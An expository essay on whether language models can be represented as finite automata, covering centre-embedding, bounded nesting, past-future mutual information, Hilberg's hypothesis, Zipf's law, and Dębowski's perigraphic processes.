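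Suppose a sentence begins with n openings, each of which is "if" or "either". The matching words, "then" and "or", must come in reverse order, because the innermost construction must finish first. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of openings, and any two of them differ at some last position. If we complete all the later constructions with the same words in both, one sentence next needs "then" and the other needs "or", so the two sequences must lead to different states. The automaton therefore needs at least 2ⁿ states after n openings. If grammar sets no limit on n, no finite number of states is enough.

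Chomsky also claimed that models which predict each word from the preceding n words do not come closer to English grammar as n increases. For any n, an embedded clause can be long enough to leave the sentence's opening word outside the preceding n words. Dębowski (2021) writes in *A Refutation of Finite-State Language Models through Zipf's Law for Factual Knowledge* that Chomsky's refutation led linguists to doubt whether statistical language models were relevant to their subject.

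The argument depends on unlimited depth. Levinson points out that a finite-state device can produce any finite number of these patterns, and he considers unlimited nesting implausible given how the brain works. Actual usage supports him. Karlsson (2007) analysed 119 genuine examples of multiple centre-embedding from seven European languages. He found at most three levels in writing and almost no multiple centre-embedding in speech. Sentences can grow much deeper in other ways, as in "This is the dog that chased the cat that caught the rat", but here each clause ends before the next one starts, so the device doesn't need to keep a growing list of unfinished clauses.

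Kornai argued in *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (1985) that the sets of sentences in natural languages are finite-state. He derived upper bounds on the number of live states, those from which the automaton can still reach the end of a sentence, and concluded that computers of the time could run finite-state parsers.

In a language model with a bounded context window, centre-embedding can make the number of states large but not infinite, because the window can hold only finitely many unfinished clauses.

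### Nesting with a limit

An automaton can still be large when nesting depth is limited. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) studies strings of brackets of k types, where each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open and at most m brackets can be open at once.

To know which brackets can come next, an automaton must record the sequence of open brackets. There is one empty sequence, k sequences of length one, k² of length two, and so on up to length m. The total is

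1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ = (kᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/(k − 1).

None of these states can merge, because each sequence of unclosed brackets needs a different sequence of closing brackets. With 100 types of bracket and a maximum depth of three, the automaton needs 1,010,101 states.

| Bracket types | States at depth 1 | States at depth 2 | States at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 100 | 101 | 10,101 | 1,010,101 |
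| 10,000 | 10,001 | about 10⁸ | about 10¹² |
| 100,000 | 100,001 | about 10¹⁰ | about 10¹⁵ |

The row that applies to English depends on what we count as a bracket type. An opening bracket might stand for a subject whose verb has not yet appeared, as in "The keys that the man lost were old". If the verb only has to agree with the subject in number, there are two types, and 15 states are enough for three levels. A grammar that checks only agreement can therefore have a small automaton, which supports Kornai's side of the argument.

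But a language model predicts the verb itself as well as its ending. "Boiled" is more likely after "The kettle that my aunt bought", and "barked" after "The dog that my aunt bought". If 10,000 nouns each had a noticeably different effect on the verb, three levels of nesting would require about 10¹² states. Many nouns have similar effects, so there could be far fewer types to track. Even so, the bracket count shows that shallow nesting can produce an explosion when the automaton must also track the words involved.

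A recurrent network needs far less memory than this list of states suggests. Hewitt and colleagues construct one that divides its vector into m slots and stores a binary code for one open bracket in each. An opening bracket adds a code, and a closing bracket removes the latest one. For an LSTM, the construction needs 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 100,000 types and a depth of three, that is 150 units. A network with a separate unit for each state would need about 10¹⁵. (They give 10²⁰, because they use the looser estimate kᵐ⁺¹.)

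They also prove that no method can do much better. At full depth there are kᵐ different sequences of open brackets, and the memory must have a different value for each. A vector of d units with p bits each has 2ᵈᵖ values, so d must be at least (m log₂ k)/p. The required memory grows in proportion to m log k, while the number of states grows as kᵐ. The network is still formally a finite automaton, with at least as many configurations as the list has entries. Only its description avoids the explosion, because the same rule for adding and removing codes applies in every configuration.

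*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for transformers, using grammars that build every sentence in exactly d levels, with no recursion. An equivalent automaton has to record which parts of the sentence are still incomplete at each level. The paper's estimate for a grammar with N types of phrase is on the order of Nᵈ states, which would be about 16 billion for 50 types and six levels. The paper's transformer uses one block of layers for each level, followed by 5d + 7 simpler layers, so its depth grows only in proportion to d.

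The construction's width is a weakness, because the number of neurons also grows with the number of different tree shapes the grammar allows. They acknowledge that their result gives no tight bound for complex collections of real sentences. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. For evidence about training, they cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which transformers with GPT-2 Small's architecture learned artificial grammars with sentences of up to 729 tokens and generated correct sentences almost every time.

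### Too many parameters to learn

In 1963, Miller and Chomsky argued that finite-state models are so large that a learner who relied on one would have too many parameters to set. These parameters are the model's probabilities, which the learner has to estimate from experience.

In the sentence "The people who rented the house by the lake last summer are back", the verb is "are" because of "people", ten words earlier. A model that predicts each word from the preceding ones therefore has to use at least the last ten words. With a vocabulary of just 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ sequences of ten words, each with its own probabilities for the next word. Even if the model had only a billion parameters, a child would have to learn about three of them every second to learn them all in ten years, or about 3 × 10⁸ seconds.

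This is an early form of the state-explosion objection, applied to a child instead of an extraction algorithm. One reply is that a state can record less than the full sequence of words. To choose between "is" and "are", the model only needs to record whether the subject is singular or plural, which takes two states instead of 10³⁰. Recording less works for agreement, but it doesn't reduce the count for recall or for independent features, where different sequences require different predictions.

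A more general reply is that a learner need not estimate each context's probabilities separately. Neural language models have millions or billions of parameters, and each parameter affects the predictions for a vast number of contexts, so training on one sentence changes the predictions for many others. The success of these models shows that a learner can predict well in far more contexts than it could ever encounter.

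This answers the objection about learning, but it doesn't help with extraction. An extracted automaton has a separate next-token distribution for each state, so it loses the sharing that made the network learnable.

Engineers meanwhile kept using finite automata. Kornai (1996) recalls in *Extended finite state models of language*, a foreword to a journal issue, that theoretical linguists accepted Miller and Chomsky's arguments "at face value", while computer scientists came to treat automata as the normal tool for working with text. By then, software could handle automata with hundreds of thousands or even millions of states. These automata did particular jobs, such as searching text or supporting speech recognition, and did not have to account for everything that affects the next word.

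Engineers who had a grammar with nesting could approximate it with a finite automaton. Pereira and Wright's *Finite-State Approximation of Phrase-Structure Grammars* describes a method they developed at AT&T for speech recognition. A parser for such a grammar keeps a stack of unfinished constructions, and the stack can grow without limit. Their method sorts the possible stacks into finitely many classes and gives the automaton a state for each combination of parser state and class. Two stacks belong to the same class if removing the segments that could repeat indefinitely makes them identical. The automaton accepts every sentence of the grammar and possibly some strings that are not sentences.

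They use a grammar that allows only the strings "aca" and "bcb" to show the danger of merging too much. If the automaton drops the stack altogether, it reaches the same state after "ac" and "bc", so it also accepts "acb" and "bca". Splitting that state in two makes the automaton exact. For larger grammars, they report that the automata "may be extremely large" and that making them deterministic can be infeasible. They reduce the problem by dividing a grammar into parts, approximating each part separately and joining the results. The method produced usable language models for speech recognition in limited domains, where a system has to handle only one kind of conversation.

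## How much must be remembered to predict text?

Counting states feature by feature requires a complete list of the features that matter, and nobody has one for natural text. Information theory gives a lower bound on the state count without such a list. The bound depends only on how much information the text so far carries about the text to come.

The measure is mutual information. For a past text X and a future text Y, it is

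I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Here H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to encode Y on its own, and H(Y | X) is the average number needed when X is already known. The difference, called the past-future information, is the number of bits that knowing the past saves on average.

### The state as a bottleneck

After an automaton reads X, its state S is its only record of X. The bound follows in three steps.

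1. Given S, nothing else about X affects the automaton's predictions for Y. X therefore carries no more information about Y than S does, so I(X; Y) ≤ I(S; Y). This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which processing a message cannot add information to it.
2. S cannot carry more information about Y than it takes to specify S, so I(S; Y) ≤ H(S).
3. Specifying one of N states takes at most log₂ N bits, so H(S) ≤ log₂ N.

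An automaton therefore needs at least 2ᵇ states to carry b bits from the past to the future. The three-state automaton from the beginning can carry at most 1.58 bits. An automaton with a billion states can carry at most 30, so remembering what it has read saves at most 30 bits in predicting the rest of the text, however long that is.

Dębowski gives this argument for hidden Markov models, which move between states at random. Step 1 still holds for them, because the past and the future are independent given the current hidden state. Random moves can reduce the number of states needed. Dębowski cites a source with two hidden states for which the smallest deterministic automaton has infinitely many. But N states can still carry at most log₂ N bits from the past to the future.

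The bound, unlike a plain count of contexts, depends on how common each context is. Suppose later text eventually reveals all 40 of the independent yes/no features from before. If both values of every feature are equally common, the past carries 40 bits and the automaton needs 2⁴⁰ states. If each feature has its unusual value only 10% of the time, each carries 0.47 bits, for a total of 18.8, and the bound drops to about 440,000 states. An exact automaton still needs all 2⁴⁰, so the bound can be far below the true state count, though never above it.

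### Hilberg's hypothesis

Some evidence about the size of the past-future information in natural text comes from Claude Shannon's estimates of the entropy of English, which he based on people's guesses of the next letter. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted these estimates with logarithmic scales on both axes. A power law appears as a straight line on such a plot, and the estimates fell close to one. Hilberg concluded that the entropy of a text grows roughly as the square root of its length.

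Taken literally, this would make each new letter of a long text almost perfectly predictable. Physicists later kept the power law but added a term for the unpredictability that never goes away. In this weaker form, the entropy of n tokens is

H(n) = hn + cnᵝ,

where h is the entropy per token that remains however much context is available, c is a constant, and β is between 0 and 1. The information that one block of n tokens carries about the next n is then

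2H(n) − H(2n) = (2 − 2ᵝ)cnᵝ.

The hn terms cancel, so the information grows as a power of the block length. If it grows without bound, the excess entropy, which is the limit of this information for long texts, is infinite, and no finite number of states is enough.

A language model with a bounded context window cannot reach that limit. GPT-2's 1,024 tokens hold at most about 16,000 bits, so its past-future information is finite. The important quantity for such a model is how quickly this information grows within the window, because the number of states grows exponentially with the information. The table compares four kinds of growth, with all constant factors set to 1 except in the first row.

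| Information carried, in bits | States needed at 1,000 tokens | States needed at a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| log₂ n | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| √n | 3 × 10⁹ | 10³⁰¹ |
| n⁰·⁸ | 4 × 10⁷⁵ | 10¹⁸⁹⁹⁴ |

If the number of bits that must be remembered grows as the square root of the text's length, a million tokens require about 1,000 bits. That is one bit for every 4,000 in the text itself, which contains about 4 million bits at 4 bits per token. But an automaton needs a separate state for every combination of those 1,000 bits, which makes 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, states. If the number of bits grows logarithmically instead, a million states could be enough for a million tokens.

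The objection therefore depends on whether the power law is real, and the evidence for it is inconclusive. Dębowski reports exponents of about 0.8 from compression programs and about 0.5 from human guessing, and describes both as upper bounds. The true exponent could be lower than either, or even zero, with the information levelling off at a finite value.

Compression overestimates the information shared between two halves of a sequence because the compression program has to learn the sequence's statistics. If the bias of a coin is known, the first million independent flips don't help predict the next million. But a general-purpose compression program isn't given the bias and has to estimate it from the flips, which adds bits to the output. Compressing the halves separately adds these bits twice, so compressing them together saves about 10 bits, which look like shared information. Natural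 text has far more to learn than one number, so the error can be much larger.

Those 10 bits can be seen as genuine, because the first half does help someone who doesn't know the bias to predict the second. Dębowski distinguishes that person's probabilities from those of the process that produces the text, and the past-future information can grow under the first while being zero under the second. The distinction matters less for extraction, because a trained language model has one definite distribution. If the model must infer an author's style or subject from the context, what it infers counts as past-future information in its own predictions.

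The compression estimate is consistent across several languages. *There Are Fewer Facts Than Words* (Dębowski, 2022) cites an exponent of 0.8 for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Japanese. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) adds that this exponent is stable for collections of billions of tokens, whereas Hilberg's 0.5 relied on "meager evidence" from lengths of up to 100. But a compression program could overestimate the exponent in the same way for every language, so the estimate is still only an upper bound.

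### Estimates from language models

A large language model predicts text much better than a compression program does, and it doesn't start from scratch with each text. *L2M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 405B to estimate how much information two adjacent parts of a text share, in books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia articles.

Their direct method scores the second part twice, once after the first part and once alone. The average difference in log probability estimates the information. The second part often starts in the middle of a sentence, but when it is scored alone, the model treats it as the beginning of one. They corrected for this by using counts of token pairs for the first two tokens. Their other method avoids the problem by never scoring the second part alone. It compares the second part's score after the true first part with its score after the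 first part of some other text.

Both methods gave clear power laws over thousands of tokens. When the two parts had unequal lengths, the fitted exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83, depending on the texts, the split and the method. These are close to the exponent from compression, even though compression is a very different method.

Chen and colleagues argue that the true exponents are probably higher. The sentence problem inflates the direct estimate at short lengths, and the model's failure to capture some connections between the parts lowers it at long lengths, so both errors flatten the curve. In support, they found that Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3, which they consider worse models of long texts, gave lower values at long lengths. Their argument is plausible, but neither method gives a guaranteed bound, because each compares two scores from an imperfect model and both scores are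 wrong. They also point out that such estimates can fail badly. An earlier study by other researchers reported an exponent of 0.82, but its figures implied the impossible result that 50 symbols carry more information about the next 50 than about the next 150.

In the NeurIPS version, Chen and colleagues write that they "rigorously verify" the law in natural language. The fit over thousands of tokens is good evidence for growth at those lengths. But the hypothesis rules out every finite automaton only if the growth continues indefinitely, which the fit cannot show.

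The fitted curves imply that the two parts of a 1,000-token text share roughly 500 nats of information, or about 700 bits. An automaton needs more than 10²¹⁰ states to carry that much from the first part to the second. One with a billion states can carry only 30 bits, so its total log loss on the second part must be at least 670 bits higher than that of the best possible predictions. If the estimate is roughly right, merging similar contexts cannot bring an automaton small enough to store close to a good model's average accuracy.

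The absolute figure is less certain than the growth, because Llama may have been trained on many of these books and articles, and a memorised text becomes much easier to predict once the context contains enough of it to identify it. Even if the true figure were 100 bits, the automaton would still need about 10³⁰ states.

### Memory and states

Chen and colleagues define a network's history state as the smallest set of stored numbers that, together with the current token, determines its predictions. This is the key–value cache in a transformer and the fixed-length vector in a recurrent network or a Mamba model. The history state can carry no more information than its size in bits, and the current token adds at most log₂ T bits for a vocabulary of T tokens. The history state must therefore grow at least as fast as the past-future information. They call this requirement the L²M condition. An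 exact real number could hold unlimited information, so their proof for continuous states needs further assumptions, such as how smoothly the network responds to small changes in the state.

A transformer's cache grows in proportion to the text, so it meets the condition without any change to the model. Chen and colleagues note in their slides that this growth is faster than a power law with an exponent below 1 requires. But a network with a fixed-length vector must get larger to handle longer texts. Chen and colleagues also stress that meeting the condition doesn't guarantee good predictions.

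The condition is far more demanding for an automaton, as it was with nested brackets. A network can hold the 700 bits in 44 numbers of 16 bits each. But if the network's memory has to grow as nᵝ, the number of states in the automaton has to grow exponentially in nᵝ.

### Correlations between distant tokens

An older argument against finite-state models of text uses a simpler quantity, the information that one symbol gives about another symbol d positions later. We can estimate it without a language model by counting pairs of symbols that distance apart.

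In ordinary finite-state sources, this information decays exponentially. For example, if a two-symbol source repeats its last symbol with probability 0.9, two symbols at distance d match with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8ᵈ. One symbol gives about 0.008 bits of information about the other at distance 10, and about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ bits at distance 100. Under a power law such as 1/d, the information would fall only tenfold between those distances.

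The 0.8 is the second-largest eigenvalue of the source's table of transition probabilities. Raising the table to the power d gives the probabilities for d steps, and every eigenvalue below 1 shrinks exponentially as d grows. Lin and Tegmark (2016) prove in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* that the same exponential decay occurs in any finite Markov chain or hidden Markov model in which every state can reach every other and the states don't repeat in a fixed cycle.

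In measurements of English Wikipedia, articles from the magazine *Slate* and French text, the information one character gives about another decayed roughly as a power law with distance. However, poems seemed to account for most of the long-range information in the French sample, and markup code for most of it in the Wikipedia sample.

They also show how nested structure can produce a power law. Suppose a grammar builds a text as a tree in which each symbol branches into two at the next level. Two symbols at distance d typically have a common ancestor about log₂ d levels up, so the path between them has about 2 log₂ d steps. The information they share decays exponentially with the number of steps, and therefore as a power of d.

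Cover and King criticised reports of power-law decay in language in 1978, arguing that such decay is impossible in a Markov chain of any order. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby reply in *Predictability, complexity and learning* that language need not be a Markov process. They grant that existing measurements may not cover long enough distances to show the eventual rate of decay.

That concession is important, because a finite automaton can imitate a power law over any limited range. Its correlations are a sum of exponentials, with a term for each eigenvalue below 1, and the terms can decay at very different rates. Consider five terms that fade over distances of about 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, each with a tenth of the weight of the one before:

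e⁻ᵈ + 0.1e⁻ᵈᐟ¹⁰ + 0.01e⁻ᵈᐟ¹⁰⁰ + 0.001e⁻ᵈᐟ¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.0001e⁻ᵈᐟ¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

| Distance d | Sum of the five terms |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00046 |
| 10,000 | 0.000037 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000000045 |

Up to 10,000 tokens, the sum falls roughly tenfold whenever the distance grows tenfold, much as 1/d does. As each term fades, one that decays more slowly makes up most of the sum. The sum falls exponentially only after the slowest term has faded.

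A hidden Markov model with 32 states can produce power-law correlations over thousands of tokens. It keeps five independent yes/no features, each changing at a different rate, and at each step it outputs the value of one of them, choosing the slower ones less often. Its 32 states can carry at most 5 bits from the past to the future, so these correlations are not evidence that text needs a large automaton.

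Lin and Tegmark consider only a model whose state is the last 1,000 symbols, which needs about 10⁶⁰² parameters even with an alphabet of four. Matching only the correlations can take far fewer parameters, as the 32-state model shows.

Their own experiment with an LSTM, which is formally a finite automaton when it runs on a real computer, also fits this explanation. They trained the network on Wikipedia and generated a megabyte of text from it. Correlations in this text roughly followed a power law, though at long distances they were weaker than those in Wikipedia. A Markov model based on pairs of characters had about 1,000 times as many parameters, but at distances of five or more it captured less than a fifth as much information as the network.

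Chen and colleagues give an extreme example of text with long-range correlation but little to remember. If every token is a copy of the first, any token determines every other at any distance. But the two halves of the text share only the identity of that one token, so an automaton with an initial state and one state per vocabulary item models the text exactly. Chen and colleagues also constructed two families of artificial data whose pairwise correlations decay identically, while the information between two halves grows as a power of the length in one family and as its logarithm in the other. Of these two measures, only the information between long blocks gives a bound on the number of states.

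### What distant context adds to predictions

The mutual information between two halves of a text also measures how much context helps prediction. If the statistics are the same throughout the text, encoding the second half alone takes about as many bits as encoding the first half. The mutual information is then the number of bits used for the first half minus the number used for the second when the whole text is encoded from left to right. If the two parts are unequal, the same subtraction applies to the beginning and end of the text, each as long as the shorter part.

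We can use this to check the estimate of 700 bits for a 1,000-token text. The shorter part has at most 500 tokens, so tokens at the end of the text must be at least 1.4 bits easier to predict, on average, than those at the beginning. This difference is large, which is another reason to suspect that memorised texts contribute to it. The difference also includes the benefit of nearby context, because the first few tokens of a text have hardly any.

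Chen and colleagues compared models more directly by plotting prediction error against position in 4,096-token passages, with all models trained on the same collection of old books. A GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million were about equally good early in a passage, but GPT-2 was better later on. A GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters was worse than a Mamba model with 790 million at first, but caught up by the later positions. Since the transformers' advantage appears only after a lot of text, it probably comes from context that the Mamba models' fixed-length vectors did not retain.

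These models are small, and the passages are short compared with the million-token windows of current systems. By Hilberg's formula, the next token takes about h + cβnᵝ⁻¹ bits to encode given n tokens of context, so the improvement still available from further context shrinks as nᵝ⁻¹. Going from 4,000 tokens to a million achieves about two-thirds of the remaining improvement if β is 0.8, and about 94% if β is 0.5. In both cases the gain from each added token keeps falling, but the number of bits the model must store keeps rising, and the automaton's state count rises exponentially with that number.

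## Do Zipf's law and rare words rule out a finite number of states?

Zipf's law is another power law of text, and it is easier to measure than past-future information because it requires only counting words. It relates a word's frequency to its rank, its position in a list of words from most to least common. The word of rank k has a frequency proportional to k⁻ᵅ, with α close to 1. The list has a very long tail of rare words, and a finite automaton may seem badly suited to a vocabulary that never stops growing.

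Suppose that a vocabulary of 50,000 words follows the law exactly, with α equal to 1.

| Rank | Share of all words | Expected occurrences in a 100,000-word novel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 8,774 |
| 100 | 0.088% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 0.00088% | 0.88 |
| 50,000 | 0.00018% | 0.18 |

The 1,000 most common words make up about two-thirds of the novel. More than 41,000 of the others are so rare that we would expect each to appear in it less than once.

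Under Heaps' law, the number of different words in a text of t words is roughly proportional to tᵝ, with β between 0 and 1. In his 2025 paper, Dębowski roughly estimates α, the exponent in Zipf's law, at 1 and β at 0.8 for texts of about a million words. With β at 0.8, a text ten times as long has about 6.3 times as many different words. In theory β should equal 1/α, but these estimates don't satisfy that, and he treats Zipf's law as a useful approximation, not an exact formula. Roughly half of the different words in a text occur in it only once.

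Language models read tokens instead of words, and this changes the two laws in different ways. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) studies byte-pair encoding, a common method for choosing the tokens. It starts with single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours, makes that pair a new token and repeats. Each merge adds one token, and designers choose when to stop, so the vocabulary is finite. The vocabulary growth described by Heaps' law therefore has to level off for tokens. Zipf's law becomes more accurate, because the merges keep creating rarer tokens. On a collection of film reviews, the Zipf exponent approached 1 as the number of merges increased.

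New words still appear, but as new sequences of familiar tokens, so an automaton's table covers every token it reads. Its state must, however, include the beginning of any unfinished word, in combination with everything else it records.

### One state can satisfy both laws

Neither law constrains the number of states. A one-state automaton draws every word from the same distribution, which can follow Zipf's law. *A Note on Zipf's Law, Natural Languages, and Noncoding DNA Regions* (Niyogi and Berwick, 1995) describes this source as a biased die with one word on each side. The paper was a reply to researchers who had found that noncoding DNA fits Zipf's law better than coding DNA and concluded that noncoding DNA is more like a language.

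They also built a finite-state grammar that obeys Zipf's law exactly. With four words, A, B, C and D, it produces eight sentences.

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 2/12 |
| A B | 1/12 |
| B A | 3/12 |
| C A | 2/12 |
| C B A | 1/12 |
| D A | 1/12 |
| D B A | 1/12 |
| D C A | 1/12 |

The word A occurs in every sentence, B in half of them, C in a third and D in a quarter. No sentence repeats a word, so the word frequencies are in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 that Zipf's law requires. A similar construction works for any number of words. The die and the grammar have the same word frequencies but very different structures, so you can't tell from the frequencies which of them produced a text.

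An automaton with one state can produce text whose vocabulary grows forever. A typist who presses 26 letter keys and the space bar at random, with equal probability, is a one-state automaton with 27 symbols. Any string of letters between two spaces counts as a word, so new words never run out. A formula that Berman and Stapleton cite for such random text gives a Zipf exponent of ln 27/ln 26, or about 1.01. The text approximately follows Zipf's law, and its vocabulary grows as a power of its length.

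Neither law depends on word order. Shuffling a novel's words leaves every word's frequency unchanged but destroys nearly all the information an automaton would need to store.

### Most of the transition table is empty

A skewed vocabulary does make an automaton harder to extract. The transition table needs an entry for every combination of state and token, so a million states and 50,000 tokens require 5 × 10¹⁰ entries. A billion tokens of text can fill at most a billion of them, or 2%, and the share is much smaller for rare tokens. Under Zipf's law, the token of rank 25,000 would occur about 3,500 times in that text, so at least 99.6% of its million entries would be empty.

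Wei and colleagues call this problem transition sparsity. Their weighted automaton has one matrix per word, with a row of transition probabilities for each state. If a word never occurs while the network is in a given state, they have no transitions to count, so that state's row is missing from the word's matrix.

They use Zipf's law to estimate how common missing rows are. In a dataset of N words with a vocabulary of m, the word of middle rank occurs about

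2N/(m ln m)

times. One of their datasets has 205,927 words in total and 20,317 different ones, which gives a middle count of about two. They grouped the network's outputs into 40 clusters for this dataset. A word seen twice can fill at most two rows, so for about half the vocabulary at least 38 of the 40 rows are missing.

If those missing rows are filled with zeros, the automaton's weights all become zero as soon as it reads a rare word in a state where that word was not observed. If they are filled with equal probabilities, the automaton loses the information in its current state and gains none from the word. Wei and colleagues instead combine the word's observed rows from other states, giving more weight to states with similar outputs, and add some probability of staying in the current state. On this dataset, the automaton's agreement with the network's classifications was 26% with zeros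 and 80% with their method. For most combinations of word and state, the automaton's behaviour therefore comes from the rule for filling missing rows rather than from observations of the network.

Someone who can run the model can partly get around this shortage of observations. An extraction program can take one context for each state and run the model on it followed by each token in turn, as the algorithm of Carrasco and colleagues does. That takes 5 × 10¹⁰ runs for the example above, and more to work out which state each result belongs to. This is a lot of computation, but it grows only in proportion to the vocabulary, because rare tokens add columns to the transition table without multiplying the states.

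### Names that come back

Rare words multiply the number of states needed when they recur within a text. Few texts mention a person called Okonkwo, but a text that has done so once will probably do so again. Suppose a name has a one-in-a-million chance of being the next word before its first appearance and a one-in-a-hundred chance afterwards. Two contexts that have introduced different sets of names then need different predictions, and therefore different states. With 30 candidate names, there are 2³⁰ such sets, or about 1.07 billion, and each needs its own state.

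Most texts introduce only a few names, so this count includes many unlikely sets. But the pool of names is much larger than 30, and there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five names from 10,000. An automaton that doesn't record a name gives it a probability 10,000 times too low at each later mention, which adds about 13 bits to the log loss each time.

Linguists call the tendency of words to recur in clusters burstiness. The typist's text lacks it, because a word that has just appeared is no more likely to appear again. Dębowski lists burstiness among the features of text that complicate the simple power-law picture. Unlike Zipf's law, burstiness is evidence about memory. But it doesn't prove that the number of states is infinite, since a text of bounded length can introduce only a limited number of names.

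### Dębowski's argument from facts

In 2021, Dębowski combined Zipf's law with the recurrence of factual knowledge in a five-step argument for an infinite number of states.

1. Represent knowledge as an infinite sequence of bits, z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, which answer an endless list of yes/no questions. The sequence is algorithmically random, meaning that it can't be compressed: any program that prints its first n bits is itself at least about n bits long.
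2. Represent a text as a series of statements. Each one picks a question number k at random, with probability proportional to k⁻ᵅ for some α greater than 1, and gives the answer zₖ. Two statements about the same question always agree.
3. The number of different facts in n statements then grows as n to the power 1/α. This is Heaps' law for facts instead of words.
4. Two neighbouring passages of n statements reveal many of the same facts. Because those facts can't be compressed, the information that the passages share also grows as a power of n.
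5. In a finite-state process, the shared information can't grow that fast. No finite-state process can therefore have produced the text.

Steps 1 and 2 define the Santa Fe process, which Dębowski devised on a visit to the Santa Fe Institute in 2002. It is the simplest example of a class he calls perigraphic processes. A process is perigraphic if its statistics are the same throughout the text and the expected number of facts that some fixed program can extract from n symbols grows as a power of n. The program answers questions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the count stops at the first one it gets wrong or can't answer. This program stands for a reader's command of the language, so the facts can be expressed in any way that a program can decode. Dębowski proved that no finite-state process over a finite alphabet is perigraphic.

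Mutual information depends on whose probabilities we use, so Dębowski measures the shared information in steps 4 and 5 by program length instead. The shared information is then the length of the shortest program that outputs the first passage, plus the length of the shortest program that outputs the second, minus the length of the shortest program that outputs both. This quantity is the same for every reader, but no program can compute it exactly.

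By this measure, shared information can grow without limit even in a finite-state process. Its probabilities may have endless, patternless digits, and a longer passage lets a reader estimate more of those digits. But a deterministic automaton with k states and D symbols has only about kD output probabilities, and n symbols reveal each to about log n bits. The shared information can therefore grow only in proportion to kD log n, which any positive power of n eventually overtakes.

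"Eventually" can mean after a very large amount of text. For a million states and 50,000 tokens, kD is again 5 × 10¹⁰. If the shared information were n⁰·⁸ bits, it would not exceed kD log₂ n until n was more than 10¹⁵ tokens, far more than the trillions used to train language models. The theorem is about an endless stream of text, and a large automaton could violate its conclusion over more text than anyone could check.

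### Facts in the table and facts in the state

The bound depends on the number of symbols, D, so it gives no limit when the alphabet is infinite. The Santa Fe process has an infinite alphabet, since each of its symbols is a complete statement such as "the answer to question 17 is yes". Once the facts are fixed, the process is memoryless, so one state is enough to produce it. That state's output table gives each true statement its probability and each false one zero. The table holds all of the automaton's infinite knowledge, so the state doesn't need to store any. Dębowski at one point includes this version among the processes that cannot be finite-state, but it is finite-state by his own definition, and his theorem doesn't cover it.

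Real models have finite vocabularies, so Dębowski constructed a second example, the Oracle process, with only the symbols 0, 1 and 2. *From Letters to Words and Back* (2024) describes it as an encoding of the Santa Fe process. Each statement consists of a question's number in 0s and 1s, a 2 to mark the end of the number, and the answer. In his numbering, "01" stands for question 5, so "0121" means the answer to question 5 is 1.

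An automaton has to store the question to give the right answer after the 2. Any two different strings of digits need different states, even if their answers agree. If they shared a state, their answers would also have to agree whenever the same further digits were added to both. We could then work out infinitely many of the facts from others, and the sequence would be compressible after all. There are infinitely many strings of digits, so no finite deterministic automaton is exact. Dębowski's theorem extends this to automata that move between states at random.

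The Oracle process needs infinitely many states, but their number grows only linearly with the number of facts. Each new fact adds one question and so at most one more string to remember. A million facts require about a million states. For a reader who doesn't know the facts in advance, the number of states grows exponentially. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) describes the Santa Fe process from this reader's point of view, as one that generates each answer when it is first needed and stores it from then on. After 30 facts have come up, there are 2³⁰ possible sets of answers, and each requires its own state.

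A language model uses facts stored in its weights and facts found only in the context. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is in the weights, and an extracted automaton can store it in its output table. The automaton needs a state for text where the capital of France comes next, but it doesn't need one for every combination of capitals. If the butler in a story is left-handed, only the context contains that fact, so the state has to record it along with every other fact introduced so far. Facts from the context therefore multiply the number of states, because the automaton needs a state for each combination of them, whereas learned facts only add to it.

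The Oracle process also shows how many states an approximate automaton can save. Suppose the automaton has one state for each question number of up to L digits and guesses the answers to questions with longer numbers. If each number has an even chance of ending at every step, an automaton with L = 9 needs about 1,000 states and guesses on only 0.1% of statements. The number of different facts in a text then grows as the square root of its length. If it grew with an exponent of 0.8, the numbers would have to be longer, and the same accuracy would take 39 digits and about a trillion states. Merging question numbers whose remaining answers all agree reduces the two counts to roughly 220 states and 37 billion states. Both automata still guess blindly on infinitely many questions, as the theorem implies, but the smaller one could be drawn, while the larger would be very hard to build.

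### Is language perigraphic?

Dębowski describes his argument as "hypothetical", because it refutes finite-state models of language only if language resembles a perigraphic process. Nobody has verified that it does. He knows of no program that could reliably estimate from text how fast facts accumulate, and he suspects that none could without further assumptions about the source. It is much harder to show that the facts recurring in a text can't be compressed further and don't slowly change than it is to find them.

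His reasons for believing it are mostly informal. People use language to share knowledge, and the world may contain practically unlimited amounts of it. He grants that this alone doesn't give a power law, and puts more weight on culture, which keeps generating conventions for people to learn and talk about. He concedes that people forget some of these conventions. If every fact were eventually forgotten, language would not be perigraphic, though it might still be impossible to model with finitely many states.

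Dębowski's earlier paper, *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2017), offers some indirect evidence. It proves that the number of independent facts in a text is roughly at most the number of different word-like strings that a certain compression program detects. In a sample of Shakespeare's plays, the number of these strings grew in steps, roughly as a power of the text's length, which it does not do in a Markov process. From this he supposes that the number of facts also follows a power law. But the theorem only puts an upper limit on the number of facts, which could level off even if the number of strings kept growing this way.

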